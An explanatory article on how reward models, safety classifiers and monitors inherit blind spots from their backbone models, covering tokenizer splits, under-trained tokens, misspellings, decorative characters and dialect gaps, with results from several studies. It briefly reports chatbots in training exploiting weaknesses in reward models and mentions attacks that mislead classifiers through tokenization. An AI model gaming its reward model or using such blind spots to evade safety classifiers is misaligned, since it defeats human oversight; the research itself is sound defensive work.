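# Blind spots that reward models, safety classifiers and monitors inherit from their pretrained models

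## What do safety components take from the model they are built on?

Developers of large language models use other models as judges. A reward model gives a response a numerical score meant to reflect human preference, and developers train chatbots to raise that score. A safety classifier, also called a guard model, labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. A monitor watches a deployed AI system and flags problems. Here, "safety component" means any of these three.

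Developers rarely train a safety component from scratch. They usually adapt an existing general-purpose language model, called the backbone, using a comparatively small set of labelled examples. This saves a great deal of computing, but the component starts with whatever the backbone learned or failed to learn. A blind spot is a kind of input that a component systematically misjudges. It is an inherited fault if it comes from the backbone, and a learned fault if it comes from the data or procedure used in the adaptation.

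### From text to representation

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a list called the vocabulary. The model looks up each number's vector, called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors and mixes information from earlier positions into later ones. The vector at a given layer and position, called a hidden state, is the model's representation of the text up to that point.

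In pretraining, the developer runs a large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token. A final matrix, the language-modelling head, turns the last layer's representation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Pretraining uses no labels that mark a sentence as threatening or polite, so the model learns to represent such properties to the extent that they help it predict text. A dialect that rarely appears in the text has little influence on the weights. Representations also differ by layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) describes early layers as carrying surface form, such as punctuation and word identity, and later layers as carrying meaning and intent.

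Fine-tuning is further training on data for a particular task. Most backbones have already been fine-tuned to follow instructions before a safety team builds on them. (Names ending in "Instruct" or "it" usually mark these versions.) So a fault inherited from the backbone may come from that earlier fine-tuning rather than from pretraining.

### How a backbone becomes a judge

To make a reward model, the developer removes the language-modelling head and puts a much smaller output head in its place. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) sets out the steps. The prompt and the response go through the backbone as one sequence, the last layer yields a vector for the final token, and a linear layer maps that vector to a single number. The final token matters because its vector is the only one that can draw on the whole text. With $h$ for that vector, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$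 is

$$r(x,y) = w^{\top}h + b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights of the new head. They begin as random numbers or zeros. Everything that produces $h$ begins as a copy of the backbone.

The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person (or another model) preferred. The usual training rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first response wins:

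$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-} \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability for the response the annotator preferred. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the loss equals log 2, about 0.693, when the two scores are equal, and approaches zero as the preferred response's lead grows. It is about 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

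Under this loss, each pair pushes on the weights in proportion to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score. This factor is 0.5 at a tie and approaches 1 when the model confidently ranks the pair the wrong way round, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is not quite right to describe the push as strongest where the two scores are close. The factor approaches 0 when the model confidently ranks the pair correctly, so training does almost nothing to correct a habit of the backbone that never makes the model misrank a training pair.

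The other property is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding any constant to both scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the preference data do not determine how a response to one prompt should score against a response to another. Something else must determine that, and the representations that the head started from are an obvious candidate.

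A safety classifier can use the same kind of head, but many current ones keep the language-modelling head and generate their verdict as text. Llama Guard 4, for example, generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card. Meta built it from Llama 4 Scout, whose layers contain one shared block of weights and sixteen specialised blocks, only one of which is applied to any given token. Meta removed the specialised blocks and fine-tuned the remaining model on safety data, without further pretraining. Llama Guard 4 uses Llama 4's tokenizer and image encoder.

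NVIDIA built its *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) on Google's Gemma-3-4B-it. Alibaba's Qwen team built its Qwen3Guard classifiers on its own Qwen3 models. For its reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models and several sizes of Qwen3. NVIDIA's reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

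A reward model and the model it scores sometimes come from the same checkpoint. In its technical report on Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026), NVIDIA writes that chatbots in training increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models. NVIDIA therefore built a reward model from a version of Ultra that had been through its first round of fine-tuning, and used it to train Ultra. This reward model does some reasoning and then writes its scores as text, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model produces a number through a scoring head.

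A probe involves the least construction. It is a small classifier trained on a backbone's internal activations while the backbone stays unchanged. Mohammad and Bayazıt ran labelled harmful and harmless prompts through a model, recorded the last token's vector at each layer, and computed the direction that best separates the two groups:

$$v \propto S^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}).$$

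The two $\mu$ terms are the average vectors of the groups, and $S$ measures how much the vectors of prompts with the same label vary. A new prompt's harm score at that layer is how far its vector extends along $v$. A 288-parameter network then classifies the prompt from how the score changes across layers.

A deployed probe normally uses the model it monitors as its backbone, so it needs little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has added probes to production deployments of Gemini, and the Anthropic system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a linear probe as its first stage. However, this design makes a probe dependent on one model. For example, the probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) works for a single target model and needs access to that model's activations.

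### What training can change

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *CRISP* (2026), for instance, trains both the Qwen3 backbone and a new reward head. The tokenizer, vocabulary and layer design still stay the same. Even though the embeddings are trainable, a reward model's preference data do not correct the embedding of a token that never occurs in them.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weight matrices and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each chosen one. In place of $W$, the layer uses

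$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{k}BA,$$

where $k$, the rank, is the small inner dimension shared by $B$ and $A$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. NVIDIA used rank 16 for its content-safety classifier and afterwards added the trained matrices into Gemma's weights, so the published model looks like any other. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) combines LoRA with a fully trained scoring layer. Although the original weights stay fixed under LoRA, the representations do not: a low-rank change in many layers can alter them a good deal. What the method limits is the variety of changes available to each matrix.

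Training only a model's head does not change the backbone's representations. The reward model in *OR Else* keeps a Llama-3.2-1B backbone frozen and trains a head of about one million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the total, on 8,000 preference pairs. Retraining only the last layer is an option between this and full fine-tuning. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared it with linear probes as a way to detect jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) with little compute.

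| Form of training | What changes | What stays as the backbone had it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights, plus any new head | Tokenizer, vocabulary, layer design | *CRISP*, on Qwen3 |
| LoRA | Added low-rank matrices, plus any new head | The above, and the original weight matrices | NVIDIA, on Gemma-3-4B-it |
| Head-only | The new head | The above, and every representation | *OR Else*, on Llama-3.2-1B |
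| Probe | A small classifier beside the model | The above, and the model's own outputs | Mohammad and Bayazıt, on four backbones |

### Three kinds of blind spot

Some information is lost before it reaches the model's layers. The image encoder in NVIDIA's classifier works on squares of 896 by 896 pixels, so small print in a large photograph may be lost. Length limits also remove text. *OR Else* cuts each sequence at 512 tokens, while Liu and colleagues allow 16,000, and anything beyond the limit has no effect on the score. More training on the same inputs cannot recover what was lost. The image size comes with Gemma's encoder, but the people who trained the reward model chose the 512-token limit.

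Other information reaches the backbone intact, but the backbone represents it poorly. For example, it may give a threat and a joke in the same dialect nearly the same vector. If the vectors were identical, any head on a frozen backbone would give both sentences the same score, whatever data it was trained on. Full fine-tuning and LoRA can separate the vectors if the training data contain enough examples of the distinction.

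The remaining possibility is that the representation holds the relevant information but the component misuses it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how this happens under the Bradley-Terry loss. If many of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model may give detail and politeness more weight everywhere, even where they have nothing to do with quality. Detail is then a spurious feature, one that accompanies the right label in the training data without being what makes it right.

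A probe, a simple classifier trained on a component's internal vectors, can help show whether the component represents a distinction poorly or uses it wrongly. If the probe recovers a distinction that the component's verdicts don't reflect, the information was in the vectors. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for that probe to detect.

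### Why a failure does not reveal its origin

A blind spot in a classifier is hard to trace to its backbone, as Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 show. In Meta's own tests of model responses, the classifier caught 69% of unsafe English text but only 43% on average across seven other languages. Meta warns that performance, including multilingual capability, might be limited by the model's "(pre-)training data", which could mean the backbone's pretraining data, the safety training data, or both. Llama 4, the backbone, may represent Hindi or Thai less well than English. The gap may also come from the safety data, since part of the multilingual portion was translated from English. Or Meta's pruning of the model might have damaged some languages more than others. The false-alarm rate was also lower in the other languages, at 3% compared with 11% in English. The classifier therefore flags less of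 both safe and unsafe text outside English, so some of the gap may reflect the threshold for flagging text rather than how well the model tells safe from unsafe.

A classifier can also inherit faults from the model that labelled its training data. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts and trained a range of small classifiers to reproduce its judgements. All of them could repeat a mistake made by Llama Guard 3, although none contains its weights. NVIDIA's content-safety model takes its weights from a Gemma model, and a larger Gemma model was among the judges that labelled some of its synthetic training data. If the classifier shares a fault with Gemma, knowing its backbone does not tell us whether the fault came from the weights or the labels.

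Fine-tuning can also create new faults. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained language models on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt. The models improved on unseen tasks but failed to follow the prompt in certain edge cases, such as when it changed completely. The underlying model can usually follow instructions already, so the fine-tuning is the more likely cause, though only a comparison with the model before fine-tuning could confirm it.

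### Tests for inheritance

The most direct test is to change the base model and keep the training data the same. Comparing published models is a poor substitute. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, shared a base model or had highly similar training data, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference pairs, LoRA settings and Bradley-Terry loss. The resulting models still differed in which values they scored highly. Skywork-Reward-V2 gives a broader but less tightly controlled comparison. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, the version built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, and the version built on Qwen3-8B averaged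 79.3. The 3-billion-parameter Llama version scored 77.1 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 77.8, so the gap at 8 billion parameters is not a fixed property of the two model families.

Swapping the backbone gives the clearest comparison for probes, because training a probe doesn't change the backbone's weights. Mohammad and Bayazıt used the same recipe and training set on four backbones and got average F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) from 84.7 to 89.3. Repeated runs on the same backbone varied by 0.3 points or less.

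Swapping one backbone for another cannot show which part of the backbone made the difference. Llama and Gemma differ in tokenizer, size, design, pretraining text and instruction tuning, and a learning rate that suits one may suit the other less well. It is also useful to do the reverse, keeping the model and settings fixed while varying the data. Cruz Filho and colleagues did this with two training sets, using the same teacher and hyperparameters, so any difference in scores had to come from the data.

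A narrower test varies only the pretraining seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the text. Suppose a developer pretrains five backbones that differ only in their seed, then fine-tunes each in the same way to make a safety component. A fault that appears in only two of the components must come from their pretraining runs. A fault in all five could come from the tokenizer, the pretraining text or the fine-tuning data, because they share all three. The test also requires several complete pretraining runs, which makes it impractical for most large models.

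Researchers can instead plant or remove a fault in a backbone before fine-tuning, then check whether the component changes in the same way. Using an unaltered copy of the backbone as a control gives direct evidence of cause. Christian and colleagues made such an alteration when they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to favour ten words associated with authority, but they did so to test which of several measures could detect the change. Fine-tuning may remove a planted fault more easily than one that built up over the whole of pretraining, so the loss of a planted fault would not show that natural faults disappear too.

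The easiest test is to look for the same fault in the backbone's own outputs. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to 82 nouns found in both vocabularies, and saw the same split in values as in the reward models. The split also appeared in the versions without instruction tuning, which places its origin in pretraining. A match like this is weak evidence of inheritance on its own, because pretraining text and preference labels both come largely from people, and a common human prejudice could enter a component through both. But a shared prejudice can't explain why two components trained on the same preference pairs would differ from each other in the same direction as their backbones do.

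## What does the tokenizer decide before fine-tuning starts?

Full fine-tuning, LoRA, head-only training and probing all leave the tokenizer unchanged. A safety team therefore inherits rules for splitting text that someone else fixed before pretraining, sometimes for a different model. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem et al., 2026) observes that many developers reuse an existing tokenizer by default, even when it fits the new language or subject badly.

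### How three algorithms split a word

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). A program splits a large sample of text into single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, and joins that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer then splits all later text by applying the same joins in the same order.

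*Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives "doing" and "doin" as a pair that a tokenizer may treat differently. Suppose the list contains the joins i+n, d+o, in+g and do+ing, in that order. The word "doing" becomes do-in-g, then do-ing, and finally a single token. The word "doin" stops at do-in, because no rule joins those two pieces. The model therefore receives one familiar token for "doing" and two unrelated tokens for "doin".

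WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by joining pairs, but it picks the pair that most raises the likelihood of the sample text. This favours pieces that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. To split a new word, it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this with the rest.

Unigram works in the opposite direction. It starts with a very large vocabulary, gives each token a probability, and removes the tokens that contribute least to the likelihood of the sample. For a new word it chooses the split with the highest product of probabilities:

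$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t_1 \dots t_m} \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(t_i).$$

Suppose "doing" has probability 0.0002, "do" 0.002 and "ing" 0.005. The split into "do" and "ing" then scores 0.002 × 0.005 = 0.00001, so the tokenizer keeps the whole word, which scores twenty times higher. The vocabulary has no entry for "doin", so the tokenizer uses the highest-scoring split.

The effect is easy to see in real tokenizers. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, list what several of them do when a typist swaps the last two letters of "doctor":

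| Tokenizer | Type | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | WordPiece | doctor | doc, tro |
| GPT-4o | BPE | doctor | doct, ro |
| Llama 3.2 | BPE | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| ByT5 | Single bytes | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

ByT5 has no learned vocabulary, so the misspelling only swaps two of the six bytes in "doctor", but in the other three models it removes the token for "doctor".

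Before any of these algorithms runs, most tokenizers split the text at spaces, punctuation and similar boundaries, which no token may cross. The GPT-2 and Llama 3 tokenizers, for example, separate letters from digits, so "b4" (for "before") can never be one token, however common it is. Some tokenizers also convert unusual characters into ordinary ones at this stage.

A tokenizer can lose information. mBERT's tokenizer replaces the Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") with the same unknown-text marker it uses for every other word it can't represent, so a classifier built on mBERT cannot tell such words apart. The tokenizers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma avoid this by falling back to single bytes. These models receive an odd spelling in full, but split into pieces that rarely appeared together in their training data.

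### Why fine-tuning seldom repairs the split

Fine-tuning doesn't change how the tokenizer splits text, so "doctro" will be three tokens for every reward model built on Llama 3.2, whatever preference data it was trained on.

Training can change the embeddings of those tokens, but only for tokens that occur in the data. Let $e_v$ be the embedding of token $v$, and let $x_i$ be the vector that enters the first layer at position $i$. That vector is a copy of the embedding of whichever token $t_i$ stands there. The gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $e_v$ is therefore a sum over the positions where $v$ occurs:

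$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_v} = \sum_{i \,:\, t_i = v} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

If $v$ never occurs, the sum has no terms and the gradient is zero. Only weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, still changes the token's embedding. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, describe this for training in general, and the same arithmetic holds for fine-tuning a safety component. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a thousand steps shorten an unused embedding by about 0.1%. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and many are for scripts that an English preference dataset never contains, so fine-tuning leaves their embeddings almost unchanged.

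The exception is models that use a single matrix for both the input embeddings and the language-modelling head, such as the first Gemma models. The head assigns a probability to every token at every prediction, so training moves the embeddings of absent tokens too. Land and Bartolo explain that it moves them all in a similar direction, away from the model's typical output, which adds no information about what each token means. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no language-modelling head, so even this small movement stops.

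LoRA usually leaves the embeddings unchanged, because developers normally attach the added matrices to the layers and freeze the embedding table. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, for example, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) added them only to three matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, which mixes information between positions.

The zero-gradient argument applies to rare tokens more than to ordinary misspellings. The misspelling "doctro" splits into "do", "ct" and "ro", which all occur in many other words, so their embeddings get plenty of training. The model lacks practice with that combination. Fine-tuning could teach a safety component's layers to read it if the data contain enough misspelled text, but a dataset of clean, edited responses provides little of that training.

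A developer can also extend or replace the tokenizer. Rakuten, for example, added about 16,000 tokens for Japanese to an existing model and then continued pretraining, but Land and Bartolo still found poorly trained fragments among the new tokens. Few safety teams have the data or computing budget to change a tokenizer and continue pretraining.

### Tokens that pretraining barely touched

An embedding can also be poor because the token hardly ever appeared in the backbone's pretraining data. This happens when a developer fits the tokenizer to one collection of text and trains the model on another. The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", an internet username that became a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Later models reused the vocabulary but were trained on so little text containing this token that it could trigger bizarre output.

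People first found such tokens largely by hand. In 2024, Land and Bartolo automated the search by checking embeddings for signs that their tokens had gone unused in training. In many models, weight decay shrinks an unused embedding towards zero during pretraining. At the settings Altıntaş and colleagues used (a peak learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps), it would end at under 1% of its original length. In models that share one matrix between input and output, Land and Bartolo instead looked for embeddings that pointed in the same direction as those of known unused tokens.

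They then took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. Every model they tested had such tokens, typically making up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Llama 3 8B had 556 and Gemma 7B had 800.

A model can end up with more under-trained tokens when its tokenizer was fitted to different text from the text it learns from. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers fitted the tokenizer to the model's own training text, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo 7B used the same tokenizer but trained on different text, and it had 178. A single document can create such tokens. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in the StarCoder2 vocabulary, including a Swiss German dialect name, to one file of word-game solutions.

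A reward model or classifier built on Llama 3 8B starts with the same under-trained embeddings and, by the zero-gradient argument, will probably keep most of them. It is less clear how much this harms its scores or labels, because Land and Bartolo tested whether models could write the tokens, and a safety component only has to read them. Most of the tokens are scraps of code, usernames or advertising that ordinary users rarely type, so they will probably cause a few strange errors rather than a general loss of accuracy. One proposed remedy, *GlitchPatch* (2026), aims to repair such tokens in a frozen model by splitting the affected text differently.

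### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenizer

To separate the tokenizer's effect from other differences between model families, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design, data sources and training settings but different existing tokenizers. When two vocabularies shared a token, its embedding started from the same random numbers in both models. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

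The benchmark begins with easy multiple-choice items, such as the capital of France or the number of days in a week. For each one, native speakers wrote versions with typing errors, informal phrasing, missing accents, decorative characters and other changes that users make. The measure is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{changed}}}{A_{\text{original}}}.$$

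A model that falls from 90% to 72% has a relative loss of 0.20. Averaged over the fourteen models, the losses ranged from modest to severe:

| Change to the question | Average loss | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English spelling and grammar errors | 0.11 | 0.04 (ByT5) | 0.18 (Tekken) |
| Typing and scanning noise, English | 0.15 | 0.10 (TokenMonster) | 0.19 (Aya) |
| Typing and scanning noise, other languages | 0.21 | 0.18 (three tokenizers) | 0.25 (Gemma 2, Aya) |
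| Colloquial English | 0.16 | 0.10 (GPT-2) | 0.24 (Phi-3) |
| Letters repeated for emphasis | 0.21 | 0.08 (XGLM) | 0.36 (Qwen 3) |
| Decorative Unicode characters | 0.53 | 0.11 (XGLM) | 0.61 (Comma, mBERT) |

The last row is the clearest case of a tokenizer causing a fault. XGLM's tokenizer converts most decorative letters into plain ones before splitting the text, and XGLM lost 0.11, while the other thirteen models lost between 0.51 and 0.61. The drawback is that the model can't detect that the original text was decorated.

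The overall ranking is less certain. TokenMonster, a tokenizer with a small English-only vocabulary, had the lowest average loss at 0.17, but its model was also the least accurate on the original questions and so had less accuracy to lose. The other thirteen averages lie between 0.22 and 0.27, and much of their order could be chance. When the team retrained the Llama 3.2 version from two other random starting points, the averages for the three runs were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27.

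Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size or length of training. Their figures support this better for some changes to the text than for others. Models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer had average losses of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. But in twenty published models, most of them trained for far longer, the average loss from English spelling and grammar errors was only 0.03, compared with 0.11 in the controlled set. For decorative characters it was still 0.46. Long pretraining seems to teach a model common English misspellings, probably because they appear often on the web, but to help much less with forms that remain rare.

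Four of the published models appear both with and without instruction tuning, which allows a rough check of what fine-tuning does. General instruction tuning had no consistent effect on the average loss. The loss fell from 0.21 to 0.16 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.17 to 0.15 for Gemma 2 2B, rose from 0.17 to 0.19 for Llama 3.2 3B, and stayed at 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### The same text, split differently

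Some of TokSuite's changes affect more than the tokens. When "week" became "weak" in the question about days in a week, six of the fourteen models got it wrong, even though each word has its own token. That error may have more to do with meaning than with splitting. Ghosh and Jyothi removed this ambiguity by keeping every character and changing only where the text was split. A word of $n$ letters has up to $2^{n-1}$ possible splits, so "time" has eight if all its pieces are in the vocabulary. The tokenizer always produces the same one, called the canonical split, and models see almost no others in training.

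The study covers 27 languages, six sets of test questions and three instruction-tuned models. Ghosh and Jyothi fed each model text split in the canonical way, in randomly chosen alternative ways, and into single characters. With random splits, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its accuracy on average, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. With single characters, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9% respectively.

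Random splits usually contain many more tokens than the canonical split, and the extra length could itself lower accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated one test using only alternatives at most 5% longer than the canonical split. English accuracy barely changed (88.0% to 87.9%), while Hungarian fell from 78.9% to 71.1% and Basque from 45.6% to 41.1%. Most other languages lost between one and five percentage points. Earlier work found that models handle unusual splits well in English, and these results suggest that English is a favourable case. Ghosh and Jyothi link greater sensitivity to languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces, but they did not separate this from how much text in each language the models were trained on.

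In one of their experiments, they used the last layer's vector for the final token of a sentence to find the sentence's translation among many candidates. A Bradley-Terry reward model computes its score from this same vector, $h$. Accuracy fell in all three models when the tokenizer split the text differently, so the vector depends on the split as well as on the text's meaning. A trained reward head might ignore the part of the vector that changes with the split, but nothing in the usual training objective requires it to.

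Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to reduce the sensitivity. They used LoRA to fine-tune a model on up to thirty copies of each of 1,116 English questions. In one version, all the copies had the canonical split, and in another, the splits ranged from canonical to single characters. With thirty copies, the model trained on varied splits lost 8.6% of its accuracy when tested on random splits, while the model trained on identical copies lost 9.4%. The benefit extended to other languages, even though all the training was in English and the embeddings stayed frozen.

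However, the model had lost only 8.5% before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning made it slightly more dependent on the canonical split, and fine-tuning on varied splits roughly cancelled that increase. The training did improve accuracy on every kind of split, from 71.8% to 74.8% on random ones, but it didn't remove the weakness the model already had. For single characters, the relative loss fell slightly, from 16.0% before fine-tuning to 15.5%.

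### From general language models to safety components

The closest parallel to a safety classifier is the work by Wegmann and colleagues. They pretrained small BERT models (an older type of language model, here with 110 million parameters) that differed in their BPE tokenizers. They then fine-tuned each as a classifier for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same. Finally, they tested the classifiers on the original text and on copies with simulated typing errors:

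| Vocabulary size | Original text | With typing errors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 10.3 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 13.3 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 12.9 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 14.0 |

All the models had the same design and went through the same fine-tuning, so the tokenizer's effect survived it. The smallest vocabulary, which splits text almost into single characters, held up best against typing errors but had no such advantage on dialect. It was also the least accurate on clean text, which helps to explain why developers don't choose it. Vocabularies of 32,000 tokens or more did better on tasks that depend on spelling and style, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. A safety classifier may need both abilities, because it should give a threat the same label however the writer spells it, but may also need to notice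 when a spelling carries its own meaning.

Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) found in *TokenBreak* that the type of tokenizer predicted which fine-tuned safety classifiers an attacker could mislead. But tokenizer type and model family varied together in their comparison, so model family could also explain the result.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize to modern models, because Wegmann and colleagues pretrained on only 750 million tokens, which is tiny by current standards. TokSuite's results for published models suggest that ordinary English typing errors would hurt a modern backbone far less. Rare characters and less common languages are more likely to cause problems.

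The effect of an odd spelling also depends on the kind of output the model produces. A multiple-choice answer changes only if a wrong option scores higher than the right one. A classifier compares a score with a fixed threshold, so a small shift is enough to change the label of a borderline text. A reward model compares two responses to the same prompt, so an odd spelling in the prompt affects both scores, and part of its effect may cancel out. If the odd spelling is in only one response, it affects only that score, and the model may rate a good answer lower because of its spelling.

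A researcher could measure the tokenizer's effect directly with TokSuite's fourteen published models. They could train each one into a reward model on the same preference pairs, then compare how much the models' scores change when a response contains a misspelling that doesn't affect its meaning.

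## Are dialects and languages that the backbone handles badly also misjudged by safety components?

Even a perfect tokenizer would leave a model with little practice in a dialect that hardly appears in its training text. The pretraining loss is an average over all the tokens in that text. If a dialect supplies a share $p$ of them, the loss is

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{mainstream}} + p\,L_{\text{dialect}}.$$

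If the dialect's loss has weight $p = 0.001$ in the total loss, lowering it by 1 reduces the total only as much as lowering the mainstream loss by about 0.001. Training therefore does little to improve how the model handles forms found only in the dialect.

Much of what a model learns from mainstream English carries over to other English dialects, because they share most of their words and grammar. Problems are more likely where the dialects differ. In African American Language, for example, "she be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is working now. A backbone trained on little text that uses this grammar may represent the two meanings almost identically.

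### Reward models and African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on the same preference pairs in two dialects. They removed the coding items from RewardBench and kept 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response in mainstream English. A program converted all the text into African American Language, using ten grammar rules and ten rules for spelling words as people pronounce them. Speakers of the dialect had checked the rules in earlier work. For example, the program dropped "is" and the possessive "'s" to turn "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

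All 17 models chose the better response less often when the text was in African American Language. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model scored a refusal higher when a question about a PIN was in mainstream English, but scored a reply that disclosed the PIN higher when the text was converted to African American Language. A fixed penalty for dialect can't explain these errors, because both responses in each pair were converted and the penalty would cancel out.

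Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that a response received in each dialect. On the converted text, every model scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. Some of the penalty on converted text may therefore be due to awkward phrasing, since the speakers who checked the spelling rules rated the converted text only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the human-written pairs are also unlike the text that reward models normally judge, because they are mostly tweets scored without a prompt.

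When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models also scored a reply in mainstream English above the same reply in the user's dialect, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer in mainstream English whichever dialect the user writes in. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

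These results don't show where the lower accuracy originates. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets and offer this as a partial explanation. The four models built on Llama 3 8B lost 2, 4, 5 and 6 points, nearly the full range across all 17 models, so the backbone alone doesn't determine the loss. Three models built on Mistral 7B lost only 1 or 2 points, which hints at some effect of the backbone, but the two groups' preference data also differed.

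### Looking for the gap inside the backbone

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) traces the gap between dialects and standard English from the tokenizer to the reward model, using three sets of matched texts. The first pairs tweets in African American Language with human rewrites in standard English. The second contains passages that a program converted into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The third has 1,200 problems in algorithms, logic, maths and planning, each in both African American Language and standard English.

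To check that the pairs had the same meaning, Elle used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was above 0.98 for the converted passages and 0.92 for the tweets, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Yet eight language models all solved fewer of the problems when they were written in African American Language. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 50.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.1% to 88.0% for GPT-5.5.

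Across seven tokenizers, African American Language needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English. Appalachian and Chicano English also needed more, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. Elle also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. In the converted passages, perplexity was 4.9 times the standard English level for Singaporean English, 4.0 times for Indian English and 3.1 times for African American Language. The two dialects that needed the fewest tokens were the hardest to predict, so token count is a poor guide to how well a model handles a dialect.

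The character-level test separates the tokenizer from the rest of the model more directly. Elle gave nine instruction-tuned models the same problems split into single characters, without changing their weights. This split treats "building" and "buildin'" alike. If uneven splitting during use caused the accuracy gap, the gap should shrink in this test.

The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The models' next-token predictions were also less certain for the African American Language version in 93% of pairs under both ways of splitting. A probe could still identify the dialect with at least 86% accuracy. Elle's introduction describes the gap on the input side as narrowing, but the detailed results show no consistent change.

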